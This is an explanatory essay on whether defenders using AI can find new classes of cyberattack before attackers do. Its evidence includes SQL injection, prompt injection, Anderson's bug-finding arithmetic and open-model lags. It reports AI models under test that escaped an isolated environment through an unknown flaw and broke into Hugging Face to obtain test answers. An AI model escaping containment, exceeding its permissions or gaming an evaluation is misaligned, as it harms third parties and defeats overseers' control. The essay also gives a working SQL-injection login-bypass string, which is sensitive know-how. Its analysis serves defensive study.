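# Whether defenders with equally capable AI can find new classes of cyberattack before attackers do

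## What a new attack class is, and what finding it first means

An attack class is a family of vulnerabilities in different systems that share one underlying cause. Most attacks use a flaw from a class that defenders already know. Occasionally someone discovers a new class, and many systems turn out to have a weakness that nobody had been guarding against.

Defenders and attackers now use AI models for much of their search for software flaws, and people disagree about what this means for new classes of attack. The symmetry argument is that defenders who have the same AI as attackers can find new classes first. The asymmetry argument is that attackers keep the advantage because they need only one channel that nobody anticipated, while defenders must anticipate all of them. Part of the disagreement is about what "new", "first" and "equally capable" mean, since a claim can be true under one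 meaning and false under another.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and SQL injection

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its designers meant to forbid. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. SQL injection, one of the best-known attack classes, shows the difference. SQL is the standard language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a website checks logins by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a command like this one:

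`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'rosebud'`

A visitor who enters `alice' -- ` as the name closes the quotation early, and the two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment. The database skips the password check, and the site logs the visitor in as Alice. The vulnerability is that the site pastes text into commands, and the exploit is the text the visitor typed.

The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the main public catalogues of software flaws, describes SQL injection in four steps. The code reads an input, checks it poorly for dangerous characters, and builds it into a command that it sends to the database server, which runs it. Rapid7 (2015), a security company, attributes the attack to a failure to separate instructions from data. That cause isn't specific to one website, so SQL injection is a class of attack rather than a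 single bug.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before a fix exists. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses a narrower definition in its yearly counts, which include only flaws maliciously exploited before a patch was public. These counts omit flaws that an attacker has found but is saving for later.

### Four levels of novelty

The least novel kind of discovery is a new instance of a known class, such as another website with a login form that pastes what users type into an SQL query. A single quotation mark in the username field exposes this mistake, and *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities* (Christey, 2007) lists it among thirteen that should never appear in software built with security in mind.

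A variant is a vulnerability with the same cause as a known one, and people usually find it by starting from the known one. For example, a developer in a hurry might fix the username field but forget the field next to it. Or the developer might strip out quotation marks, which doesn't protect a field that expects a number, because an attacker doesn't need a quotation mark there. Christey saw incomplete fixes so regularly that he made them a separate stage in his account of how people discover a typical product's flaws. Researchers call the deliberate search for variants "variant analysis".

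A new technique within a class lets attackers do more with a flaw whose cause specialists already understand. In *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, Litchfield showed how to work out the structure of a hidden database from the error messages that a website displays. Litchfield assumes that the attacker can already run SQL commands through the site, so what is new is how much the attacker can then learn. In second-order SQL injection, another such technique, the hostile text takes effect in a different process from the one that first handled it, so Christey expects people reading the code to miss it more often.

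A new attack class involves a cause of vulnerabilities that nobody had been looking for. SQL injection was a new class when *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* gave the first known public description of it. Jeff Forristal published the article in the hacker magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998, under the pseudonym rain.forest.puppy.

Specialists disagree about where these levels begin and end, and most of all about what counts as a class. jericho (2006), in *insert a classy pun*, complained that the security industry was more than twenty years old and still had no commonly accepted list of classes. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration comes closest, with almost 800 types and categories according to MITRE's *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory*. But MITRE arranges its entries in layers of abstraction, and it puts path traversal (getting a program to open files outside its permitted folder)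 one layer below what it calls a class, though most practitioners would call it one. MITRE also uses "variant" in its own sense, for a weakness tied to a particular language or technology. CVE North Stars' *Vulnerability Classes*, a guide for researchers, borrows a textbook's description of a class as "a mental device". That seems right, and it means that people can define classes as broadly or narrowly as they like.

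Prompt injection is a current example. An application built on a language model often puts the developer's instructions and untrusted text, such as an incoming email, into a single prompt, and the model may then follow instructions hidden in the email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes this as a new class. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes him tracing both SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser, to a recurring confusion of data with instructions. By that description, prompt injection could be seen as another case of a very old mistake. David C treats it as separate because current language models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt, so defences designed for SQL injection may fail.

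A usable test is whether the same idea works against systems that share no code. In *Can AI do novel security research?*, Kettle (2026), who directs research at the web-security company PortSwigger, applies nearly this rule to attacks on web servers. If one new trick works on several different servers, Kettle takes that as a good sign of a significant discovery rather than a one-off programming slip. By the same reasoning, ten thousand websites that install one faulty plug-in share a single flaw. SQL injection passes the test easily, because programmers working independently, with databases from competing companies, had all pasted text into commands. A specific technique can still fail on some products. When a reader objected that the MySQL database would not run a second command added to the first, rain forest puppy (2000) agreed in *Re*, a reply on the Bugtraq mailing list, but pointed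 out that "the whole world does not use MySQL".

This test isn't enough by itself, because a good new technique also works on unrelated systems. It helps to ask as well whether a complete fix for the known class would stop the attack. Keeping visitors' text out of a site's SQL commands altogether stops Litchfield's method along with every other form of SQL injection, but it doesn't stop prompt injection. That is a fair reason to call prompt injection a class and Litchfield's discovery a technique, though some cases will remain arguable.

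### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Once a class of flaw is known, defenders can test for it, even if they don't know which systems have it. In 1999 nobody had a list of all the websites open to SQL injection, but anyone who had read the Phrack article knew roughly what to type into a form to check. Defenders don't know to test for a class that nobody has thought of. In 1997 a careful team could have run every test it knew on its own website, found nothing, and still been open to SQL injection.

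Fuzzing blurs this distinction a little. It means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones make it fail, and the tester need not know in advance what mistake causes a failure. But the fuzzer has to be able to detect the failure. The login page in the example doesn't crash under SQL injection; it lets in the wrong person, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss the attack. Researchers have long wanted a broader method. *James Kettle*, a 2016 Black Hat conference profile, already lists work on detecting unknown classes of vulnerability. Kettle's 2026 system checks whether one visitor's request changes the answer another visitor receives. It can detect forms of interference that Kettle has never imagined, but someone still had to decide that the system should check for interference between visitors.

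AI is already very good at finding known unknowns. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter who does not code, describes using two free AI models to find a real flaw in six hours, in a WordPress plug-in with more than 40,000 installations. The flaw belonged to a familiar class, cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into making unwanted changes. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites one count of 97,664 published vulnerabilities for 2026 by mid-November, against 48,150 in all of 2025, and a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who attributes "a majority" of what the firm is seeing to AI search. Some of the growth arises because more organisations are now allowed to issue the catalogue numbers, as Zero Day Clock points out. But AI is also finding serious flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities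 More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that half of the flaws Google judged likely to be AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, against 26% of the others. Attackers have the skill too. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its first case of a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. All these figures, however, count individual flaws. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CVE number identifies one flaw in one product, while a type of flaw gets a separate CWE number, so a hundred thousand new CVE entries need not include a single new class. Kettle opens with "We all know AI can find bugs" and moves on to whether it can invent attacks, and the wider debate has shifted in the same direction. If both sides can find ordinary flaws easily, a class that neither side is searching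 for becomes much more valuable.

### Three meanings of "first"

Finding an attack class first can mean being the first to think of it, to prove it works on a real system, or to remove the flaw from the systems people use. These steps can be years apart, and different people can be first at each.

SQL injection shows how much the choice matters. Forristal had conceived the class by December 1998. eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* more cautiously counts Forristal among the first to document it, and somebody else may have known earlier and kept quiet. In February 2000, rain forest puppy's *How I hacked PacketStorm* gave a public proof on a real site, explaining a break-in at a well-known security website through its forum software and including a section on the solution. Criminals began using the method broadly only roughly a year and a half before eWeek's *An Unpleasant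 Anniversary* (2009), according to an IBM research manager in that article. Many sites were still vulnerable then, and in 2015 Rapid7 was still explaining why the flaw was so persistent.

According to the public record, defenders were the first to conceive of SQL injection and prove that it worked, provided that a hacker who publishes a break-in together with the remedy counts as a defender. But they were far too slow to close the vulnerability. They had about ten years' warning, and criminals still found enough vulnerable websites to attack on a large scale.

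Publication also makes it harder to count a defender's discovery as a win, because describing a new class in public reveals it to attackers on the same day. A published fix doesn't stop attacks by itself. Mascellino reports that Google counted about 18 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 the year before, but the zero-days among them rose only from eight to eleven. Google attributes most of the growth to attackers moving quickly on flaws that already had a patch.

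### Three meanings of "equally capable"

"Equally capable AI" most plainly means that both sides run the same model, which is stricter than running models of similar strength. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), a press release about research by the company Echo, reports that three leading models searched the same code and agreed on just one of 121 potential security issues. The issues were not confirmed flaws, so the true overlap could be larger or smaller. Still, two sides with equally strong models may search in quite different places. The model's version also matters. Kettle tested whether models could reinvent an unpublished technique when given a related idea as a hint. Earlier models never did, while newer ones succeeded 30% of the time.

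"Equally capable" can also mean having the same computing budget. Most attempts to find something new fail, so the number of attempts matters a lot. Kettle's system started from 30,000 candidate attacks and, if left running long enough, would try more than a billion combinations on every website in its target list. A volunteer who maintains a small program could use the same model and never come close to that many attempts.

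Defenders and attackers with equally capable AI may still differ in access and time. A defender normally has the target system's source code and design documents, while an attacker may have to probe it from outside. But the attacker chooses which system to probe. Makers' safeguards can also leave two users of the same model with different abilities. While building his system, Kettle was refused help with connecting an AI agent to a tool for sending requests to real targets. If defenders receive a model some months before attackers do, they have a head start, meaning a period in which they hold a capability that attackers lack. The symmetry argument is easier to defend during a head start than after it, when the two sides are equal.

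Otto's WordPress flaw shows that defenders can have at least as good a model and as much access as someone else and still leave a flaw for that person to find. The plug-in's developers could have used the same free models as Otto, and they knew their own code far better than a reporter who had to learn the basic terms along the way. The flaw was still there when Otto spent six hours looking for it.

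## The symmetry argument: the same AI can search for defenders

The symmetry argument is a claim about what defenders can find if they search, so a flaw like the one in Otto's plug-in doesn't refute it. The argument has four premises:

1. Finding a new attack class is a search, and AI can carry out that search.
2. Defenders can run the same AI as attackers.
3. Defenders search under conditions at least as good as the attackers', counting access to the target, permission to test it, money, and what each side already knows.
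4. Defenders who find a class first can deny it to attackers.

If attackers and defenders search equally well, each side has an even chance of finding any given class first, so attackers would still be first to about half of the new classes. To do better, defenders have to search more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in July that defenders should be able to use ten times as much computing power as anyone else (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). If the chance of being first were simply proportional to computing power, defenders with that advantage would find ten out of every eleven new classes first. Attackers would still find the eleventh first, and the asymmetry argument is that one class may be enough for them.

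The evidence for premise 1 is incomplete. Kettle's models could sometimes reinvent a technique from a hint, which is well short of inventing a class unaided. Premise 4 depends on repairs, and repairing SQL injection flaws took far too long. Premises 2 and 3 depend mostly on who gets the best models, on what terms and at what price, and AI companies decide much of that.

### Who makes the argument

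Brockman's *The Defender's Window* (August 2026) gives OpenAI's version of the argument, which is that AI makes old flaws easier for attackers to find but also gives defenders new ways to find and fix them, and that defenders have the better models for now. Earlier that year, OpenAI had begun to release its hacking capabilities only to defenders it trusted. Brockman estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's controls, were only a few months behind. The "window" is the time before attackers catch up. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, published in September, names two structural advantages of defenders: they can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use the strongest models before attackers have anything as good. It also describes a "Defense Factory", a system in which AI agents continuously look for flaws in a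 company's software, confirm them, and write and test fixes.

Brockman gives the example of a personal website. A publicly available OpenAI model found 13 issues in it in about 15 minutes, including an insecure version of a common code library, and then fixed them over an hour. Few people would pay a specialist to do that for a simple personal site, so this is a real gain for defence. But the issues Brockman describes are all of familiar kinds. More than 250 people took part in OpenAI's own security drive and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI's figures also count individual flaws rather than new classes of attack.

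OpenAI sells the tools it recommends. Brockman's ten steps for defenders include the company's coding agent, its security plug-in and its restricted model for defensive work, though Brockman adds that competitors offer many alternatives. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's public account of a serious security incident in July ended with a pitch for its own products, and Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* observed that Brockman's advice includes "buying more AI". This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with figures that only OpenAI has published, and to look at people outside the company who reach similar conclusions, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

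In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that AI tools for finding flaws are even more valuable to defenders than to attackers, because a defender who finds a flaw can patch it and deny it to attackers "forever". Schneier presents this as the optimistic view and lists five unknowns that could undermine it, such as whether AI will learn to write secure code and how quickly customers will install fixes. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, which he wrote with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron six months earlier, warned that the balance already favoured attackers and that AI threatened to tip it completely in their direction.

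Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the boldest version of this argument. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one ending, kills everyone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everybody else's defences barely improve. He expects the "endgame" of cybersecurity to strongly favour defence. If very capable bug-finding AI is openly available, he argues, developers will run it on every change to their code and find all the bugs before release. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, compiled by an AI research tool, which is thin support for such a strong claim. He acknowledges being more optimistic than most experts.

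These arguments all concern software flaws in general, and extending them to new classes of attack is a large step. Schneier and Buterin both make concessions on this point. Schneier expects attackers to turn to loopholes, which are things a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Buterin expects some flaws to survive because human intentions are complicated and hard to model accurately. SQL injection fits both descriptions rather well, because the database ran the commands it received, as its makers had designed it to.

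Brockman's and Buterin's arguments also rely on different conditions, so evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other. Brockman's window exists because defenders have better models than attackers, which is a reason to restrict the strongest models. Buterin thinks defence fails when one actor gets very far ahead, and concludes that capable AI should spread widely. Someone could hold both views about different periods, and favour restricting a new model for a few months before letting it spread.

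### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, makes an older and more general form of the argument, borrowing an idea from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, since an extra mark never hurts.

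Christiano imagines a world in which AI with goals that conflict with ours controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. Suppose the humans form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep about 99% of all influence. The argument that humans can copy the AI rests on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much.

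In cybersecurity, the corresponding claim is that defenders with similar resources can run any search that attackers can run. But suppose an attacker's strategy is to find one flaw and break in through it. A defender who copies that strategy exactly gets a way to break into somebody else's computers. This might deter an attack, and Buterin mentions a common view that the best defenders can do is stockpile undisclosed flaws for deterrence. It doesn't protect the defender's own computers, which requires repairing the flaw everywhere it matters.

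Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail, and several apply here. If people can't build AI that reliably does what they want, they can't copy a strategy that depends on such AI. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes a version of this problem in cybersecurity, where attackers who don't mind collateral damage lose less when an unreliable AI agent goes wrong. Humans also need food, air and functioning societies, which an opponent can threaten. Similarly, a hospital has to keep its systems running, while a criminal group has little that it must keep online.

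Another of Christiano's exceptions is that a small, coordinated group may beat a larger, uncoordinated one. The last is that humans want many things besides influence over the distant future, so they may spend only some of their resources on it. If the AI spends all its resources on influence and humans spend a tenth of theirs, the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9%. Most organisations are in the humans' position, because security is a small part of what they do, while an attacker's whole job is breaking in.

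### Whether defenders can get the same AI

Anyone can use a free model, but the strongest ones are often restricted. OpenAI's April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, describes Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted defenders more capable models with fewer refusals. More powerful or permissive models come with stricter conditions, which can include identity checks, legal declarations and monitoring. OpenAI argues against limiting such models to a very small number of approved partners, saying that attackers won't wait and that existing models are already useful to them. Anthropic had been more restrictive with its model Mythos, which it declined to release publicly.

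In May 2026, Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* questioned how much Anthropic had achieved by withholding Mythos from general release. The UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, comparable in capability. A company called Aisle had also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. Schneier suspected that Anthropic couldn't have afforded a general release anyway, because Mythos was so expensive to run. Aisle's result may be weaker evidence than it seems, because reproducing a discovery is easier than making it. The availability of GPT-5.5 is a stronger reason to doubt that withholding Mythos would give defenders a long head start.

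A much-discussed test of premise 2 came in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for many users, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with their refusals reduced. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. One of them was a research prototype more capable than the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

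Hugging Face's investigators had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, which kept stolen credentials and other sensitive data inside the company. With it, they did in hours what would usually take days. According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), the use of GLM-5.2 received even more attention than the intrusion. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought the incident was the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

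The incident is evidence against premise 2 as things stood that week. The intruder had stronger AI and fewer restrictions, and the defenders couldn't use the commercial models they were paying for or could have paid for. Their weaker model was still good enough for the job, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. This is somewhat reassuring about defenders' ability to respond to attacks, but less so about their ability to find flaws first, because OpenAI's models found these flaws before Hugging Face did. The entry points that Hugging Face describes belong to known classes.

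Defenders can deal with refusals in two ways. Hugging Face, which says its experience is no argument against safeguards on commercial models, advises others to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident. A local model avoids refusals, but attackers can download it too. Brockman advises defenders to apply for trusted access early and practise with it, which preserves the head start for those who get approval in time. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the break-in.

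Refusals matter even more in a search for new classes than in an investigation, because the search consists of inventing attacks and trying them. An AI that helps only with recognisably defensive work will be of limited use. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders must build attacking agents, confine them to audited practice networks, and use what they learn to train other agents that can only defend. They reason that safeguards won't stop attackers who control open-weight models, so withholding the skill from defenders gains little.

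Small organisations are the hardest case for the symmetry argument. *The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even if defensive AI improves faster than offensive AI, local governments and volunteer maintainers may lack the tools, expertise or staff to respond. OpenAI's plan concedes that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't operate the strongest models directly, and proposes to reach them through intermediaries such as security companies. The objection is weaker for finding new classes of attack, because the supplier of a hospital's database software, or an outside researcher, can find a new class in that software for every customer at once. The hospital still has to apply the fix, and nobody else is likely to search the parts of its systems that it built or configured itself.

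### How long a head start lasts

If attackers depend on open-weight models, the head start is roughly the time it takes those models to catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this lag for hacking ability, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's overall range for 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks general capability with an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from those with secret ones.

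| Source | Ability measured | Period | How far open-weight models lagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| The Decoder, on AISI's results | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

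The difference between public and private test results suggests that some of the apparent catching up comes from models having seen similar questions in training. The lag may also widen again. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes American government tests in which Chinese models' hacking ability kept rising but stayed behind American models'.

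Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly each side works. Suppose that a new model is the first one able to find a certain class. Let *W* be the time defenders wait for access, *D* the time they then need to find the class, *L* the lag before attackers get an equally good model, and *A* the time attackers then need. Defenders find the class first if

*W* + *D* < *L* + *A*.

If attackers' access lags by five months, defenders wait one month for approval, and each side searches for three months, then defenders finish after four months and attackers after eight. That leaves defenders four months for repairs. If approval takes three months instead, and other work stretches the defenders' search to six, they finish after nine months, one month after the attackers. Approval is meant to protect the defenders' head start, but a three-month wait uses up three of its five months.

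Each new generation of models gives a new lead to defenders who get access promptly. If the lag stays constant, their models will always be several months ahead of open-weight ones, and in that sense the window never closes. Over time, though, open-weight models become able to find flaws that defenders should have repaired but haven't. Brockman's urgency makes most sense as a warning about that backlog of unrepaired flaws.

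Opinions differ on how much a lead of a few months matters when the AI is very powerful. Commenting on Buterin's essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) feared that defenders six months behind a hostile superintelligence would lose, possibly because it would think of a strategy they hadn't. This is similar to the worry about unknown attack classes, except that the defenders are behind instead of ahead. Tom Davidson replied that six months seemed manageable, because an AI takeover would also need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. An attack on software doesn't have that delay, so Davidson's reply is less reassuring for cybersecurity than for takeover in general.

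The calculation also leaves out attackers who don't need open-weight models. A state might build its own strong model. An attacker might trick a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards, a possibility Hugging Face considered before it knew who was behind the intrusion. The head start over such attackers could be close to zero.

### Access to code and permission to test

Even with identical models, defenders may search under better conditions. One advantage is their access to source code and design documents. Schneier lists the value of source code as the first of five unknowns. He expects AI soon to be good enough to find flaws in commercial products without it, and OpenAI drew a similar lesson from July, when its models found new attack paths in real systems without seeing the code. Source code gives defenders of open-source software no advantage, because attackers can read it too.

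Design documents may keep their value for longer, because a searcher has to know what the designers meant to forbid in order to spot a vulnerability. Crashes are easy to recognise, but a flaw that lets the wrong employee approve a payment looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the company's rules. Brockman describes OpenAI's agents as continually testing "security invariants", the properties the company believes its systems always have, which an attacker has to guess. Knowing these properties helps most with unfamiliar attacks, because a test of whether the wrong person can approve a payment works regardless of how that person managed it, but it helps only with properties that somebody thought to write down.

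Defenders also have permission to attack their own systems as often as they like, while an attacker who tries thousands of things on a live target risks detection. OpenAI's agents run suspected attacks in isolated copies of its services, and this seems to matter a great deal. They reproduced only 19.5% of findings this way, and the false-positive rate after such testing was 0.81%. An outsider usually can't copy a company's whole internal network. But attackers can install most commercial and open-source products and test them in private, so the defenders' advantage is large for a company's own services but small for widely used software.

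Defenders can also share what they find. Withers points out that they can pool intelligence and training data openly, which attackers who must work in secret often can't do. Schneier sees pooling as a way to spread the cost of research over everyone who benefits. Attackers spread their costs by using one discovery against many targets, and Schneier notes that fixing a shared flaw often takes cooperation between all the suppliers involved. Sharing is unusually valuable for a new class of attack, because all defenders can learn what to test for from one defender's discovery. It is uncertain whether defenders will share enough. Brockman asks AI companies, security firms and software maintainers to pass on validated findings, which suggests that they don't yet do it enough.

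### Cost, and the freedom to pick a target

Older security tools cost almost nothing to run once written, so defenders could use them everywhere. Withers argues that the strongest AI costs real money each time it runs, and that it performs better the longer it runs, with gains that continue into hours of work. The cost of a thorough search therefore grows with the amount of software. Defenders have to search all of it, while attackers can spend their whole budget on a small part.

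For example, suppose a company has 1,000 pieces of software to check, and an attacker picks ten of them. If the company spends ten times as much as the attacker, as Brockman hopes, and spreads the money evenly, it spends a hundredth of the attacker's budget on each piece. The attacker spends a tenth of its budget on each of its ten, which is ten times as much as the company does.

Defenders can spend more on some systems than on others, and Brockman tells them to start with those that face the internet or hold sensitive data. If a hundred companies use the same software and split the cost, the disadvantage in the example becomes a tenfold advantage. Withers reports that the price of a given level of AI capability has also fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, although developers still charge tens of dollars per million output tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word) for their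 most advanced models. Defenders can therefore run last year's AI nearly everywhere, but a wealthy attacker can concentrate this year's AI on one target.

Searching for new classes of attack probably suits defenders better than searching for individual flaws. Finding every flaw would mean searching every piece of software, and Withers doubts that the search would ever end, since complex programs contain a practically inexhaustible supply. Someone who thinks of a new class has to prove it in only one place, and checking other systems for it usually takes much less work than the original discovery. A few well-funded teams could therefore search for new classes on everybody's behalf, if they look at enough different kinds of system. An attacker who concentrates on an unusual one, such as the control software of a particular power grid, might still find a class that those teams had no reason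 to look for.

Withers expects that AI will tend to favour defenders slightly, though the rising cost of the best models might change that. Withers gives more space to the attackers' possible advantages than to the defenders', but says this isn't because the evidence for the attackers' advantages is stronger.

### Secret knowledge

The two sides may also start with different knowledge. Intelligence agencies look for what Schneier calls "nobody but us" exploits, which use flaws they believe no one else can find, and some agencies may know entire attack classes that nobody has published. Withers notes that public reporting has often lagged behind what states can do, though the lag is probably smaller in AI than in earlier information technologies because private companies have driven most of the recent progress.

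Secret knowledge could be more valuable now that AI can build on it. An agency could use its unpublished methods as hints, like the ones that helped Kettle's models, to search in places that defenders with the same model would have no particular reason to try. Defenders also have private knowledge in their incident records and the internal designs of their systems, and OpenAI's agents already keep notes from earlier investigations to guide later ones. But those notes mostly concern flaws that someone has already found, so an agency's unpublished methods are a better starting point for finding the next class of attack.

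## The asymmetry argument: one missed channel is enough

An intelligence agency with an unpublished method doesn't have to know more than all defenders put together. It has to know one thing that they don't. The asymmetry argument extends this to attackers in general, and has four premises:

1. Some attack classes are still unknown, and new technology keeps adding others.
2. An attacker who finds one of them before defenders do can break in with it.
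3. Defenders can't tell which one an attacker will find, so they have to find them all.
4. Equally capable AI speeds up both searches, but it doesn't let defenders finish theirs.

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI and add that failure harms defenders far more than attackers. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can adjust the attack and run it again, but a defender whose AI misses one attack may lose the whole system, and false alarms disrupt normal work. Partly for these reasons, they expected AI to favour attackers in the short term, but thought the balance might later move towards defenders.

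Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. If defenders could find every class of attack, an attacker who needs only one unknown class would have none left to find. Whether they can is partly a mathematical question, which people were working on long before AI could do the searching.

### A million bugs and a lone attacker

*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, contains the classic calculation. Suppose that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that a tester would need a billion hours, on average, to find any particular one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers from the British Army's computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and information-sharing deals with allied governments,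 which together give him the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

With a million bugs that each turn up once in a billion hours, a tester finds a bug every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in the first year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 in the same year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but both figures are ten times too high for the inputs Anderson chose. In 10 million hours, Brian would find 10,000 bugs, which is 1% of the million, so he has only a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson's figures would be right if Brian had 100 million hours.

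The slip overstates Brian's chances, so correcting it strengthens Anderson's point. Brian has 10,000 times Paddy's resources and will still almost certainly miss the one bug that matters. Anderson also says Brian will have found it after ten years, but at 10 million hours a year the chance is just under 10%, and by then Paddy has found about nine more bugs. Even at 100 million hours a year, the chance is only 63%, because a random search never guarantees any particular find. At that rate, the chance that Brian has found all ten of Paddy's bugs is about 1%.

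Anderson considers possible ways out for Brian. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 times as much testing for each useful find, and has to recruit volunteers or trade information with other groups. But Brian's 10 million hours still uncover only 1% of the bugs that matter. Brian could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find every bug in it. Anderson thought this unlikely to happen soon, because it would make applications harder to write, and software companies compete for the developers who write them.

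The remaining way out, a single fix that may remove many bugs at once, is the most relevant to attack classes. If half of the million bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a stretch of memory, a new compiler might remove them all. That would be a major gain for the defender, but it would only double Paddy's time per find, from 1,000 hours to 2,000. Suppose such fixes removed every known class and left only one unknown class, which made up 1% of the original million bugs. Paddy would then need 100,000 hours to find one, or a hundred years of spare time. A thousand AI agents working at the same speed would need a little over four days, if they could recognise that kind of bug at all.

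### What a million agents would change

AI changes Brian's side of the calculation too. If a bug takes *θ* hours to find on average, the chance that a searcher has found it after *t* hours is

1 − exp(−*t*/*θ*).

The term exp(−*t*/*θ*) is the chance of still having missed the bug after *t* hours of searching, and it falls by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. With *θ* at a billion hours, Brian needs about 3 billion hours for a 95% chance of finding Paddy's bug, which would take 300 years at his present rate. A million AI agents, each doing the work of one of Anderson's testers around the clock, would take about 125 days.

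| Chance of having found a given bug | Hours of testing | Time for a million agents | Bugs still missed, out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 10 hours | 990,000 |
| 50% | 0.7 billion | 29 days | 500,000 |
| 95% | 3 billion | 125 days | 50,000 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 billion | 288 days | 1,000 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 billion | 576 days | 1 |

A defender with enough agents can therefore escape Anderson's trap, but even at a dollar an hour, the 3 billion hours of AI time needed for a single product would cost $3 billion. The calculation also assumes that the agents don't keep repeating one another's searches.

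If Brian fixes everything his million agents find in 125 days, he is very well protected against Paddy, who would need 20,000 hours to find one of the 50,000 bugs that remain. An attacker who also has a million agents would find one in 72 seconds, so fixing 95% of the bugs gives Brian little protection against an equal opponent. The attacker's search doesn't slow down much until Brian has fixed almost all of them. With one bug left, the attacker's million agents would need about six weeks to find it.

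### Why more searching can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, turned this pattern into a general result. They asked what happens when both sides increase their investment together. Suppose a system has *N* vulnerabilities, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. If the finds are random, the attacker can expect to hold

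*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

vulnerabilities that the defender has missed, as long as neither side has found them all. In a system with ten vulnerabilities, two finds on each side leave the attacker with 1.6 usable ones on average. Five finds each leave 2.5. After that the number falls, to 1.6 when each side finds eight and to zero when the defender finds all ten.

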